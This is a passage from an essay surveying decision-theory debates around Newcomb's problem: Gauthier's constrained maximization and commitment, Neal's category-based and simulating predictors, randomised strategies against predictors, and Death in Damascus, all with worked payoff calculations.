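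They also offer a variant in which the million is in its box from the start, and lifting the lid of the $1,000 box opens a trapdoor under the million 99% of the time. They expect few two-boxers to take the $1,000 in that game, and they think it resembles Newcomb's problem more closely than two-boxers admit. But CDT recommends leaving the lid alone in the variant because lifting it *causes* the loss, whereas in Newcomb's problem leaving the $1,000 has no effect on whether the million is there.

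The golf comparison fits worst when the predictor made its forecast long before the player was born, which is like the ball being in flight before the golfer has picked up a club. Viger and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have foreseen the whole causal chain leading to the choice, but they concede that only the last small part of that chain would be the player's own decision-making.

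### When does it pay to be readable?

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) asks which kind of agent does best among others who can partly read it. He compares two kinds in the prisoner's dilemma, where the predictor is another player with something to lose. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for itself, so it exploits cooperators whenever it can. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it reads as cooperators, provided it expects to do better that way than if everybody defected. It defects against anyone else, which makes it harder to exploit.

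If everyone can read everyone perfectly, the comparison is simple. Two constrained maximizers cooperate, and every other pair defects. Constrained maximizers then do better than straightforward ones whenever they have some chance of meeting each other. Gauthier also considered the more realistic case in which agents can read each other only some of the time. His condition uses the following quantities (the letters p, q and r have new meanings here):

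- Exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays u′, mutual defection pays u, and being the victim pays 0.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximizer succeeds in exploiting a constrained one. If it doesn't, both defect.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

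A constrained maximizer meets one of its own kind with probability r and a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r. Its expected payoff is

r[pu′ + (1 − p)u] + (1 − r)(1 − q)u = u + rp(u′ − u) − (1 − r)qu.

A straightforward maximizer gains only when it finds a constrained one to exploit:

r[q + (1 − q)u] + (1 − r)u = u + rq(1 − u).

Constraint pays when the first total is larger. Taking u from both sides, moving the loss from exploitation to the right and dividing by rq(u′ − u) gives

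p/q > (1 − u)/(u′ − u) + (1 − r)u/[r(u′ − u)].

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains by exploiting someone with what cooperators gain by cooperating. The second is the loss from being exploited, which grows as cooperators become rarer.

Take u′ = 2/3 and u = 1/3, with half the population constrained. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must exceed 3. If constrained maximizers recognise each other 90% of the time, defectors must succeed in exploiting them less than 30% of the time. With these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r:

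| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

A lone cooperator among defectors therefore needs to be very good at telling cooperators from defectors. The payoffs matter just as much. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, where the sums are a million and a thousand, exploiting a cooperator pays hardly more than mutual cooperation. If half the population is constrained, p/q only needs to exceed 1.002. If players read each other with accuracy R, so that p = R and q = 1 − R, the condition becomes R > 0.5005, exactly the accuracy at which one-boxing overtakes two-boxing in the evidential calculation for Newcomb's problem.

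The condition depends on some generous assumptions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, points out that it leaves out accidental exploitation, which happens, for example, when a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a defector and defects while the other cooperates. Even after correcting for this, Franssen finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. Because it treats everyone else's dispositions as fixed, it can be read as covering only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, similarly objects that Gauthier has the players respond to each other when they choose acts but not when they choose dispositions.

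Mintoff also discusses a problem that arises even when agents read each other perfectly. Suppose each of two agents will cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. Each can know this about the other and still have no reason to expect cooperation, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Defining a constrained maximizer as an agent that cooperates with constrained maximizers would lead them to cooperate, but the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed looking for some independent property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second, after seeing what the other did. Programs that read each other's code face the same circularity, and FairBot is one attempt to avoid it.

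### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

Even if the condition holds and it pays to be a constrained maximizer, the temptation to switch returns once the other player has been fooled. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, presses this against Gauthier. Before the partner acts, a cooperative disposition is best because it induces the partner to cooperate. Afterwards, its only further effect can be to make the agent pass up a gain. If rational agents act on whatever disposition it pays to have, they should now adopt a disposition to defect. The partner can work this out too, and so will not cooperate in the first place. Making the disposition irrevocable would reassure the partner, but MacIntosh argues that the disposition would then force the agent to cooperate, so the cooperation would not be a rational choice.

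MacIntosh's own solution is to change what one wants. If a rational agent would benefit from preferring to cooperate with suitable partners, it should acquire that preference, and cooperating will then be the act it likes best. Changing her preferences would also give the agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle the reason she lacked to do what she is trying to intend. This solution doesn't help someone who hopes to fool the predictor, because an agent who has really acquired the preference no longer wants to switch.

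Derek Parfit objected to Gauthier that a disposition can be worth having and still lead to irrational acts. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a version of Parfit's example. Tom is transparently disposed to carry out his threats, however much it harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes, and Joe complies. Joe then takes a pill that makes him transparently disposed to ignore threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day, because of a mental glitch, Tom threatens Joe anyway. Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off. Joe was sensible to take the pill, even though it led him to ignore that last threat, which looks disastrous.

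Chappell applies this to Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel. On this reading, Rachel envies the one-boxer Irene's disposition but not her choice. She would like to have that disposition while the predictor is filling the box, and then take both boxes when nobody expects it. Gardner's readers had the same plan, so the same doubts apply. But the plan does show that one can want a disposition without approving of every act that comes from it.

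Some readers of Chappell's post replied that updateless theories are meant only for problems that are fair in Greene's sense. This excludes another of Chappell's cases, in which a demon tortures anyone who is rational enough, but not Joe's, because Tom normally responds to what Joe would do. A defender of Joe can say that the pill was a good bet if Tom rarely has glitches, and that the explosion was the result of losing that bet. Parfit could agree with all of that. He grants that the disposition was worth having, but denies that this makes the act worth doing.

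MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, calls the disputed claim the "Inheritance Principle": if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier held this principle and argued that deterring an enemy requires a sincere intention to retaliate, that the intention is rational because it deters, and that retaliation is therefore rational. The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued in reverse that retaliating after an attack does only further harm, so it is irrational, and so is intending it beforehand. Both arguments are valid given the principle, but they can't settle whether the intention or the retaliation should be judged first.

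Gauthier responded by defending the principle outright in his 1989 paper, *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor*. According to MacIntosh, he argued there that an agent can act rationally from the dispositions that rational principles recommend. The reasons for this view are clearest in a later paper.

### Gauthier's reply and his retreat

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if she expects help in return. The first farmer is retiring to Florida after the harvest, so he has no reputation to protect. He is also a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity. If he believes he will have no reason to help her once his own crops are in, he can't sincerely assure her that he will, and both will harvest alone.

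An objector, who Gauthier says might be Parfit, recommends that the farmer make himself irrational by convincing himself, falsely, that he will have good reason to return the help. Gauthier thinks this treats actions too much like beliefs. A belief can be useful and false, because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's aims. He sees no comparable standard for single actions. The farmer wants his life to go well, and a way of deliberating serves that aim through both the acts it recommends and the options it opens up. If he deliberates in a way that lets him give sincere assurances, the shared harvest becomes possible. This is therefore the rational way for him to deliberate, and returning the help is rational because this way of deliberating recommends it.

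Gauthier argues that on the objector's view rational deliberation can defeat its own purpose, and that an account which avoids this is better if one is available. He doesn't claim that the objector contradicts himself. Someone with Parfit's outlook can reply that an account of rational action doesn't have to be useful to believe. This leaves them with roughly the same disagreement that one-boxers and two-boxers had over "why ain'cha rich?"

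Gauthier is willing to drink the toxin. He imagines a person who has herself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube in her mouth and a lock set to release the toxin in the morning. He argues that if this convinced the billionaire, it would be worth an uncomfortable night, so deciding to drink, without the straps, must be better still. But the person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning, and someone who has only decided to drink does. The comparison shows how valuable the ability to commit oneself would be, but not that drinking is rational for a person who is free to refuse and already has the money.

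In the 1994 paper, Gauthier also gives up part of his earlier view. He had held that if it was rational to make a commitment, it is rational to carry it out, as long as things turn out in one of the ways the agent had allowed for. He now adds that carrying out a commitment is rational only if the agent expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. The farmer meets this condition, because a shared harvest followed by a week of helping is better than harvesting alone.

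Threats usually fail. Suppose two farmers share a lane to the public road, and one stops helping to maintain it, knowing that the other needs it and will maintain it alone. The second farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat doesn't work, carrying it out would leave him without a usable lane, which is worse than maintaining it alone, as he would have done had he never made the threat. So he can't rationally carry out the threat, and if he knows this, he can't sincerely make it.

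The test also rules out some assurances that look like good bets. In Gauthier's example, being helped and returning the help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while going without help is worth 5. An unconditional assurance is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to give one. But if his luck is bad, keeping his word would leave him worse off than if he had said nothing, and under the test he should break it. The only promise he can make is to help if his luck is good. That promise is worth 8 on average to his neighbour, who can get 9 by not helping, so she doesn't help him.

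Gauthier partly makes up for this by letting agents commit to general policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut and still be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliation. By the revised test, it should then retaliate. He makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person carrying them out. No benefit from the rest of the policy could outweigh that, so a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even when making it would have the highest expected value. He concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a life goes best as judged from every point in time.

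In Newcomb's problem, the revised test favours one-boxing for a player who formed the intention to do so before the forecast. With a 99% accurate predictor, keeping to that intention leaves her far richer on average than if she had never formed it. If both boxes are transparent, the result of the test depends on whether she sees the million. If she does, she leaves the $1,000, because she is already far better off than she would have been without her commitment. If she doesn't, keeping to one box would get her nothing, so she takes the $1,000.

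Viger and colleagues call a player like this a cooperative responder, and they notice that the predictor can't be wrong about her. If it predicts one-boxing, she sees the million and takes one box. If it predicts two-boxing, she sees the empty box and takes both. Nothing about her determines which prediction it makes, and if it picks at random, she gets the million half the time. A "defier" does the reverse, taking both boxes when the million is there and nothing when it isn't. The predictor is always wrong about a defier, so a predictor that is 99% accurate can't be meeting many of them. Gauthier's policies would help the cooperative responder if she expects to play often. The $1,000 she gives up when the box is empty is small compared with the millions that an unconditional policy of one-boxing would bring. By his test, she should therefore keep to the policy even when she sees an empty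 box, and the predictor would then have only one-boxing to predict.

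## Does the answer depend on how the predictor makes its predictions?

A predictor could be right 90% of the time by predicting two-boxing for everyone in a population where nine in ten people take both boxes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first assumed that Newcomb's predictor worked like this, because he thought almost everyone would take both boxes. Such a predictor always leaves the opaque box empty, so a player who takes only that box because "the predictor is 90% accurate" gets nothing. If she knows how the predictor works, she should take the $1,000 according to both EDT and CDT.

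Neal therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. But that accuracy is a frequency that an outside observer records, while the player must decide using her own probabilities, given everything she knows about herself. Whether her probabilities match that frequency depends on how the predictor makes its predictions.

### Sorting players into categories

Neal's realistic predictor works much as an insurer does. It sorts players by facts it can observe, such as birthplace, height, brain volume or whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it looks at what earlier players in the same category chose. In one of his examples there are two categories:

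| | Share of all players | Of all players, in this category and take one box | Of all players, in this category and take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80% | 4% | 76% |
| Category 2 | 20% | 11% | 9% |

If the predictor forecasts whatever most people in a category do, it correctly predicts 87% of players overall, but 89.4% of the two-boxers (76 out of 85) and only 73.3% of the one-boxers (11 out of 15). It can equalize these rates by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and for a random 13.9% of category 1. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group. That is the highest equal accuracy these categories allow, and it is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour taking one box.

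People may not do in a real game what they say they would do in a survey, so the predictor would have to collect its data dishonestly. It would have to convince a sample of people that they already face a predictor of some stated accuracy, watch what they choose, and lower the stated accuracy until the claim is true. Neal thinks this would be costly and unethical but possible.

Neal also describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The program didn't exist, and 65% of the people took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly from those answers. Neal thinks the 70% figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

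### What the player knows about herself

If a player in Neal's example doesn't know her category, her choice is evidence about which one she is in. If she takes one box, there is a 73.3% chance that she is in category 2, where the box is always full, and a 26.7% chance that she is in category 1, where 13.9% of the boxes are full. Together these give a 77% chance of a full box, which equals the predictor's accuracy. This meets Neal's condition that nothing she knows about herself may change the chance that the predictor is right about her. EDT and CDT therefore disagree, and she faces a genuine Newcomb problem.

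Now suppose she learns that she is in category 1 and learns how the predictor treats that category. Her box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever she does, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor is still 77% accurate, but that figure is no longer relevant to her choice.

Neal finds the same flaw in a story that Viger and colleagues tell about their oracle, Cassandra. A single parent takes one box and wins the million while philosophy students in the audience scoff. The next contestant is a philosophy student, whom Cassandra has asked only about her studies. She takes both boxes, her friends approve, and she wins $1,000. Neal thinks the story is meant to mock two-boxers, but he points out that this contestant can work out that the opaque box is empty. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other basis for the prediction.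 She is in much the same position as a player with two transparent boxes, and she would have won nothing by taking only the opaque one.

Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just started her degree and doesn't know what other philosophy students think. Her choice could then be evidence of what they would do. But if she thinks her background makes her unlike them, she has no reason to apply Cassandra's 99% record to herself.

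A player may also know her category without knowing how people in it choose. Neal calculated how confident she should be that a 70% accurate predictor is right about her. If there are two equally common categories and she has no reason to think they differ, she should be 70% confident, whichever choice she makes. If she knows that her category contains only 20% of players, this falls to about 63%. In his most lopsided example, which also gives her different expectations about the two categories, she should be 76.9% confident if she takes one box and 28.7% confident if she takes both.

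The theories can still conflict when Neal's condition fails. In the lopsided example, the box is full with probability 76.9% if she takes one box and 71.3% if she takes both. EDT still favours taking one box, but by $55,000 rather than the $399,000 it would be if the 70% applied to her.

Private knowledge is the biggest threat to the condition. A player who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor working from brain volume and birthplace could have foreseen it, and so hope to win $1,001,000. Neal answers that the predictor can keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that an argument that seems unusual to her is common among people in her category. He doesn't claim that anyone could be sure of running such a game successfully. His argument requires only that we can imagine one without assuming anything fantastic.

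### Why Neal takes both boxes

If the predictor bases its predictions on categories, Neal thinks the player should take both boxes even if his condition holds. He begins with the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that the person should smoke. Defenders of EDT can explain this by saying that she notices a craving before she decides. The craving is already evidence that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

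Neal then changes the story so that everyone has the same craving and knows the same facts, and the lesion causes smoking by making people more likely to adopt a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends it. The craving no longer shows who has the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke, because abstaining doesn't remove a lesion. Ahmed has dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd, since a lesion that causes smoking should also cause it among people who have never heard of the link with cancer. Neal replies that one can imagine a population where everybody has heard of the link.

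In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It fills every player's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every box empty. Suppose players know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A player who considers the two equally likely and regards herself as typical should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority rises from 50% to 80%. She then has the same reasons to take one box as she would if the predictor had made a personal prediction with 80% accuracy.

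The "why ain'cha rich?" argument seems to fail in this game. If anyone's opaque box is full, everyone's is, so the two-boxers in a population always end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Neal suggests that people who would still take one box are engaged in what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking", which uncertainty encourages. In real life, a forecast and a choice would have many obscure common causes. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet, any of which might connect a player's choice with the earlier choices the predictor relied on. He says a player who knew every connection would clearly take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the connections are, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

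An evidentialist can accept the facts about the impersonal game and still reject the conclusion. Suppose there are many populations, half of each kind. One-boxers average $800,000 because they mostly live where the boxes are full, while two-boxers average $201,000. Neal accepts the same point about prisoners' dilemmas played within different groups, where cooperators can do better on average because they tend to come from cooperative groups, but he replies that nobody controls which group they belong to. The dispute then returns to whether players should be compared only with others who had the same box contents, which the two sides have not settled.

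The argument from unknown connections has a similar weakness. Ahmed holds that a player's act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she learns what caused the forecast. On his view, her choices before and after learning this are different problems and can have different answers. Neal thinks that in the altered smoking case, a follower of EDT would pay to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result. He finds this clearly irrational.

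But EDT doesn't seem to give that advice. A follower of EDT would turn down even a free test, for the same reason she would pay not to look into the opaque box in Wells's example.

### Would a different theory change the forecast?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which decision theory would make people richest if a policy-maker could choose one for a whole population, through education or regulation. The answer depends on how much a player's theory influences the forecast. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when players follow CDT instead of EDT. Switching to CDT gains each player the extra $1,000 but costs her an average of Δ × $1,000,000, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001.

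We can't infer Δ from the predictor's track record. A predictor might do well using age, sex and education because those traits affect which theory people adopt. Changing the players' theory wouldn't change those traits, so the forecasts would stay the same. Δ would be zero, and CDT players would win $1,000 more than EDT players. Another predictor with the same record might use eye movements or brain activity that the theory affects. In the extreme case where the theory fully determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and EDT players win $999,000 more.

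Neal's verdict on category prediction doesn't vary in this way, because he judges the act of a player whose forecast has already been made. Sjölander, like Greene, judges the theory, so Neal and Sjölander could disagree even about category prediction. If the policy-maker acted before the predictor collected its data, the earlier players would also follow the new theory, and the forecasts would change. That would be a good reason to teach people to take one box. Two-boxers would reply, as they do to Greene, that this reason comes too late for a player already facing the boxes.

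### Could the player be the simulation?

Neal doesn't think categories could give near-perfect accuracy. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, he argues, the predictor would have to scan the player's brain and simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A player could base her choice on anything, even whether an old friend's name has an odd number of letters. Aaronson calls the task of predicting her "you-complete", meaning that anything that can do it reliably must contain, in effect, another copy of her.

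If the predictor simulates the player, the player may be the simulation. Neal made this argument in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, and his new paper does the calculations. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. The simulated player sees two boxes and thinks the same thoughts as the real one, and neither can tell which she is. The table shows what the *real* player receives in each case.

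| | Player is real, box full | Player is real, box empty | Player is simulated, real player takes one | Player is simulated, real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Gain from taking one** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates. If the player gives each possibility a probability of one half, the causal effect of taking one box is worth

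½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends one box, as EDT does. Nothing travels back in time. The simulated player chooses before the predictor fills the box and the real player chooses afterwards, and the player simply doesn't know which of the two she is.

In this version, the fooling outcome requires the simulated player to take one box and the real player to take both. A player who could tell which she was could arrange this, but if many players could, the predictor would no longer be accurate. (If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations and follows the majority, Neal finds that choosing at random can pay very slightly more than always taking one box.)

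One-boxing has the higher causal expected payoff whenever the agent's chance of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Someone who gives functionalism only a 1% chance of being true, and so has about a 0.5% chance of being the simulation, should still take one box, because its expected payoff is about $4,000 higher.

### Does the simulated player care who gets paid?

The calculations assume that a simulated player wants the real one to be rich. If she cares only about what happens to herself, nothing she does as a simulation matters to her, because the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses. She should then decide as if she were real, and CDT recommends both boxes again. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which argues for one-boxing on the same grounds as Neal, admits that the theory may fail because it assumes a simulated player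 cares about the real one.

Neal replies that it would be bizarre for the player to have no sympathy for someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially when she may *be* that person. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about "me" in such a strict sense would have no reason to care about her own future. This last point is not very convincing, because someone can care about her future self as the person she will become, and the simulated player will never become the real one. Neal also stipulates that the player in a Newcomb problem has no concern for what another participant receives, so he has to treat the real and simulated players as more closely related than two separate participants.

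But the objection defeats the argument only for a player who is almost completely selfish, at least with the usual prizes. With even odds of being simulated, she should take one box as long as a dollar for the real player is worth more to her than a tenth of a cent for herself. If the transparent box held $500,000, the real player's dollar would have to be worth more than 50 cents to her. The objection doesn't apply to a player who wants the money for a charity, since the charity benefits equally whether she is real or simulated.

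A predictor could also get around the argument by simulating a player who reasons in the same way but has different aims. Suppose the real player wants to help a hospital, while the simulated player wants to help a school and believes the winnings will go there. The choice has the same structure for both, so the forecast could be just as accurate. A real player who knew about the simulation's different aims could tell that she was not the simulation, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes. FDT would still recommend taking only one, because both players use the same procedure. If she knew only that the predictor was accurate, she could not rule out being the simulation.

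*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) accepts that a player who thinks she may be in a simulation can take one box under CDT. It also considers a predictor that doesn't simulate the player but relies on her DNA, observed at birth. CDT recommends two-boxing at every later point in her life, even if she makes her plan years before the game.

Neal would say that DNA can't make a predictor nearly perfect. He may be right about people who are undecided, but people with firm opinions about Newcomb's problem should be easy to predict from a questionnaire. They would know their own opinions too, so they might be able to infer the forecast, as the philosophy student could. It is harder to say whether a predictor could be nearly perfect without simulating the player and still leave her ignorant of its forecast. Neal's claim that CDT is right in every version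 depends on the answer.

The method of prediction matters to FDT as well. A predictor that uses categories doesn't model the player's reasoning, so Neal suspects that FDT may recommend both boxes in that case, and its followers would then win as little as CDT's followers. Alternatively, they could treat their choice as also settling what similar players chose in the past, which he finds extravagant. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT fails to recommend one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem and that its advice can change abruptly with tiny changes in the world. But the advice of Neal's version of CDT also changes abruptly, switching from two boxes to one when a simulation becomes so detailed that the player can no longer be confident that she isn't the simulation.

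Perfect simulation of a human may be impossible even in principle, because quantum states can't be copied without disturbing them. Neal notes that this obstacle doesn't apply to an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. A predictor could copy the program, run the copy faster in an identical artificial environment, and predict the original's choice perfectly. Neal leaves open what an AI player should do, because it isn't clear whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce only one, the player has in a sense already chosen when the predictor fills the box.

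## Can the player gain by acting at random?

If a player lets a coin decide, the predictor may foresee that she will toss it, and may even know how it is weighted, but can't foresee how it will land. She doesn't have to outthink the predictor, as long as she has a source of randomness it can't predict.

Some sources of randomness won't work because the predictor can reproduce their results. Neal describes a player who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The choice feels random to her until she does the sum, but a predictor that simulated her thoughts could do the sum too. The forum post *Cheating Omega* adds that ordinary software generates its "random" numbers by a fixed rule, which a good enough predictor can also reproduce. The player in the post therefore has a device that relies on quantum events.

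Suppose the player uses a random device to take only the opaque box with probability p. The usual description of Newcomb's problem covers what the predictor does if it expects one-boxing or two-boxing, but not if it expects one-boxing with probability 0.75. When a decision theory FAQ co-written by crazy88 (2013) left this gap, one commenter called it a fault in the problem, and another agreed but thought it a minor technical detail. But whether the player can gain by randomizing depends on what the predictor does in this case.

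### Three rules for filling the box

*Cheating Omega* assumes that the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is the likelier act. The player tosses two coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails, so p is 0.75 and the box is full. She gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 the fourth time, which averages $1,000,250. For any p above one half, her average is

1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000.

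The player's expected payoff rises towards $1,000,500 as p, her probability of one-boxing, falls towards one half, but drops to about $500 once she is more likely to two-box. No value of p is best, because she can always go a little closer to one half.

An ordinary scheme for fooling the predictor needed a 99.9% chance of success, because the box would be empty if it failed. Under this rule, failure only means that she takes one box because of how the coins landed, and that box is full.

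Aaronson's rule removes the advantage. If the predictor expects her to one-box with probability p, it puts in the million with the same probability p. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, he multiplies out the four possible results and finds that her average payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

Every percentage point she takes off p now costs her $9,990, so EDT recommends p = 1. CDT treats the chance of a full box as already fixed. On that assumption, every point she takes off p earns her $10, so CDT recommends p = 0, and the two theories disagree just as they did originally.

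Nozick's rule, which he repeated in the column he wrote for Gardner, is the harshest, because players who randomise find the opaque box empty. They get the $1,000 in the transparent box if their device tells them to take both boxes, and nothing otherwise. A player would do better to take both boxes without randomising, which guarantees the $1,000.

| Probability of one-boxing | Box full if one-boxing is likelier | Box full with probability p (Aaronson) | Box empty for randomisers (Nozick) |
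|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,000,100 | $900,100 | $100 |
| 0.75 | $1,000,250 | $750,250 | $250 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $490 |
| 0.49 | $510 | $490,510 | $510 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

### Are the rules fair?

Neal compares Nozick's rule to withholding the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. People often randomise in games, and the story gives no reason for the predictor to object. The rule also seems to fail Greene's test of a fair problem, because it penalises a way of deciding rather than an act. One commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggested that the predictor instead fill the box only if the probability of one-boxing is above 99.95%. This version depends only on how likely the player is to take each option, so it passes the test if those likelihoods count as part of what she "would do". But it is still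 an extra condition added to block a trick, and it doesn't block it completely, since a player just above the threshold gains almost 50 cents on average.

Aaronson's rule also depends only on p, and it can arise without being stipulated. Suppose the predictor simulates the player once, and the simulated coin lands independently of the real one. The simulated player one-boxes with probability p, so the predictor fills the box with probability p.

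The first rule needs the least justification, because a predictor that must make one forecast and is trying to be right as often as possible will forecast the more likely act. But it will be right about this player only with probability p. If the problem specifies that the predictor is 99% accurate about *her*, she must one-box 99% of the time, and she gains just $10. The larger gains in *Cheating Omega* go to a player whom the predictor predicts much less accurately than its record suggests. The post acknowledges that the predictor's record would get worse if many players used dice.

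She also has to act on the result of the coin toss. Neal imagines that half of all players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It forecasts each group's more likely act and is right 80% of the time. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, however the coin lands. If she is going to take that advice, she was never really a 0.8 player, and a predictor that knows her will leave the box empty. Gardner's correspondents, who planned to switch at the last minute, faced the same problem. A player gets the extra money only if she lets a machine choose for her or keeps to the plan she judged best beforehand, as UDT recommends.

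### Three unreliable simulations

Neal found a case in which the player gains by randomising and has no reason to go against the result of her coin toss. The predictor can't simulate her perfectly, so it runs three simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make. She knows this, and each simulated player tosses her own coin with the same weighting.

Let e be the small probability with which each of them takes both boxes. The real player gains 1,000e on average from the transparent box. She loses the million only if at least two of the three simulated players take both boxes, which happens with probability of about 3e². Her net gain over always one-boxing is therefore roughly

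1,000e − 3,000,000e².

Her expected gain over always one-boxing is largest when e is about 1/6,000, so she should one-box with probability 0.99983. She gains about 17 cents from the transparent box and loses about 8 cents through the risk that the other box is empty, for a net gain of about 8 cents.

The player herself calculates differently because she doesn't know whether she is real or simulated. She has a one-in-four chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000, and a three-in-four chance of being simulated, in which case one-boxing earns the real player a million, but only if the other two simulated players split. These considerations balance at exactly the same probability, 0.99983. She would prefer to take both boxes if the others one-boxed more often than that, because a split would be rarer, and one box if they did so less often. At the balance point she doesn't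 regret either result of her coin toss, and EDT and CDT agree.

Neal thinks the eight cents refute the idea that the real and simulated players are one person who must always make the same choice. But a defender of FDT could accept the result, because the procedure the two players share fixes how the coins are weighted but not how each one lands.

The gain grows with the number of simulations. With 101, a player who one-boxed 75% of the time would average within a dollar of $1,000,250, because the simulations would almost never produce a majority for two-boxing. A single simulation produces Aaronson's rule, and a great many come close to the rule in *Cheating Omega*.

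### When being predicted is fatal

In Newcomb's problem, acting at random can add at most $500 to the million dollars the player could have had anyway. Randomizing matters much more when a correct prediction is bad for her, because then she has no good outcome in which the predictor is right.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) turned an old story into such a problem, now called Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as planned. Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death's appointment book, based on very reliable predictions, lists a city for tomorrow, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city.

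Under CDT, he should go wherever he thinks Death is less likely to be. But if he starts to favour Aleppo, that is evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he then decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Decision theorists call a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who assumes they will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but neither choice of city is here. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) accepts that a choice in this problem may be rational without being ratifiable.

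The instability can cost money. The LessWrong entry *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the man survives. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the ticket is worth $5.50 to him under CDT, so he buys it. Once he has picked a city, he expects to die there and will sell the ticket back for a cent. If he instead keeps revising his beliefs until his inclinations settle, they settle on an even chance of each city, and he still buys the ticket.

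EDT gives him no such trouble because, as *Death in Damascus* explains, he regards himself as doomed in either city and picks the one where he can spend his last day more comfortably. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) offers FDT as a theory that handles the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. If the procedure that chooses his city also determines what the book contains, he can't escape by travelling and may as well stay where he is.

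### Is a coin worth paying for?

Ahmed's paper *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant who sells tosses of a fair coin. Death can foresee whether the man will buy a toss, but not how the coin will land. Buying a toss raises the man's chance of living from almost zero to one half. It seems the obvious thing to do, and EDT recommends it. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* (2018) reproduces Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends it, however small the fee.

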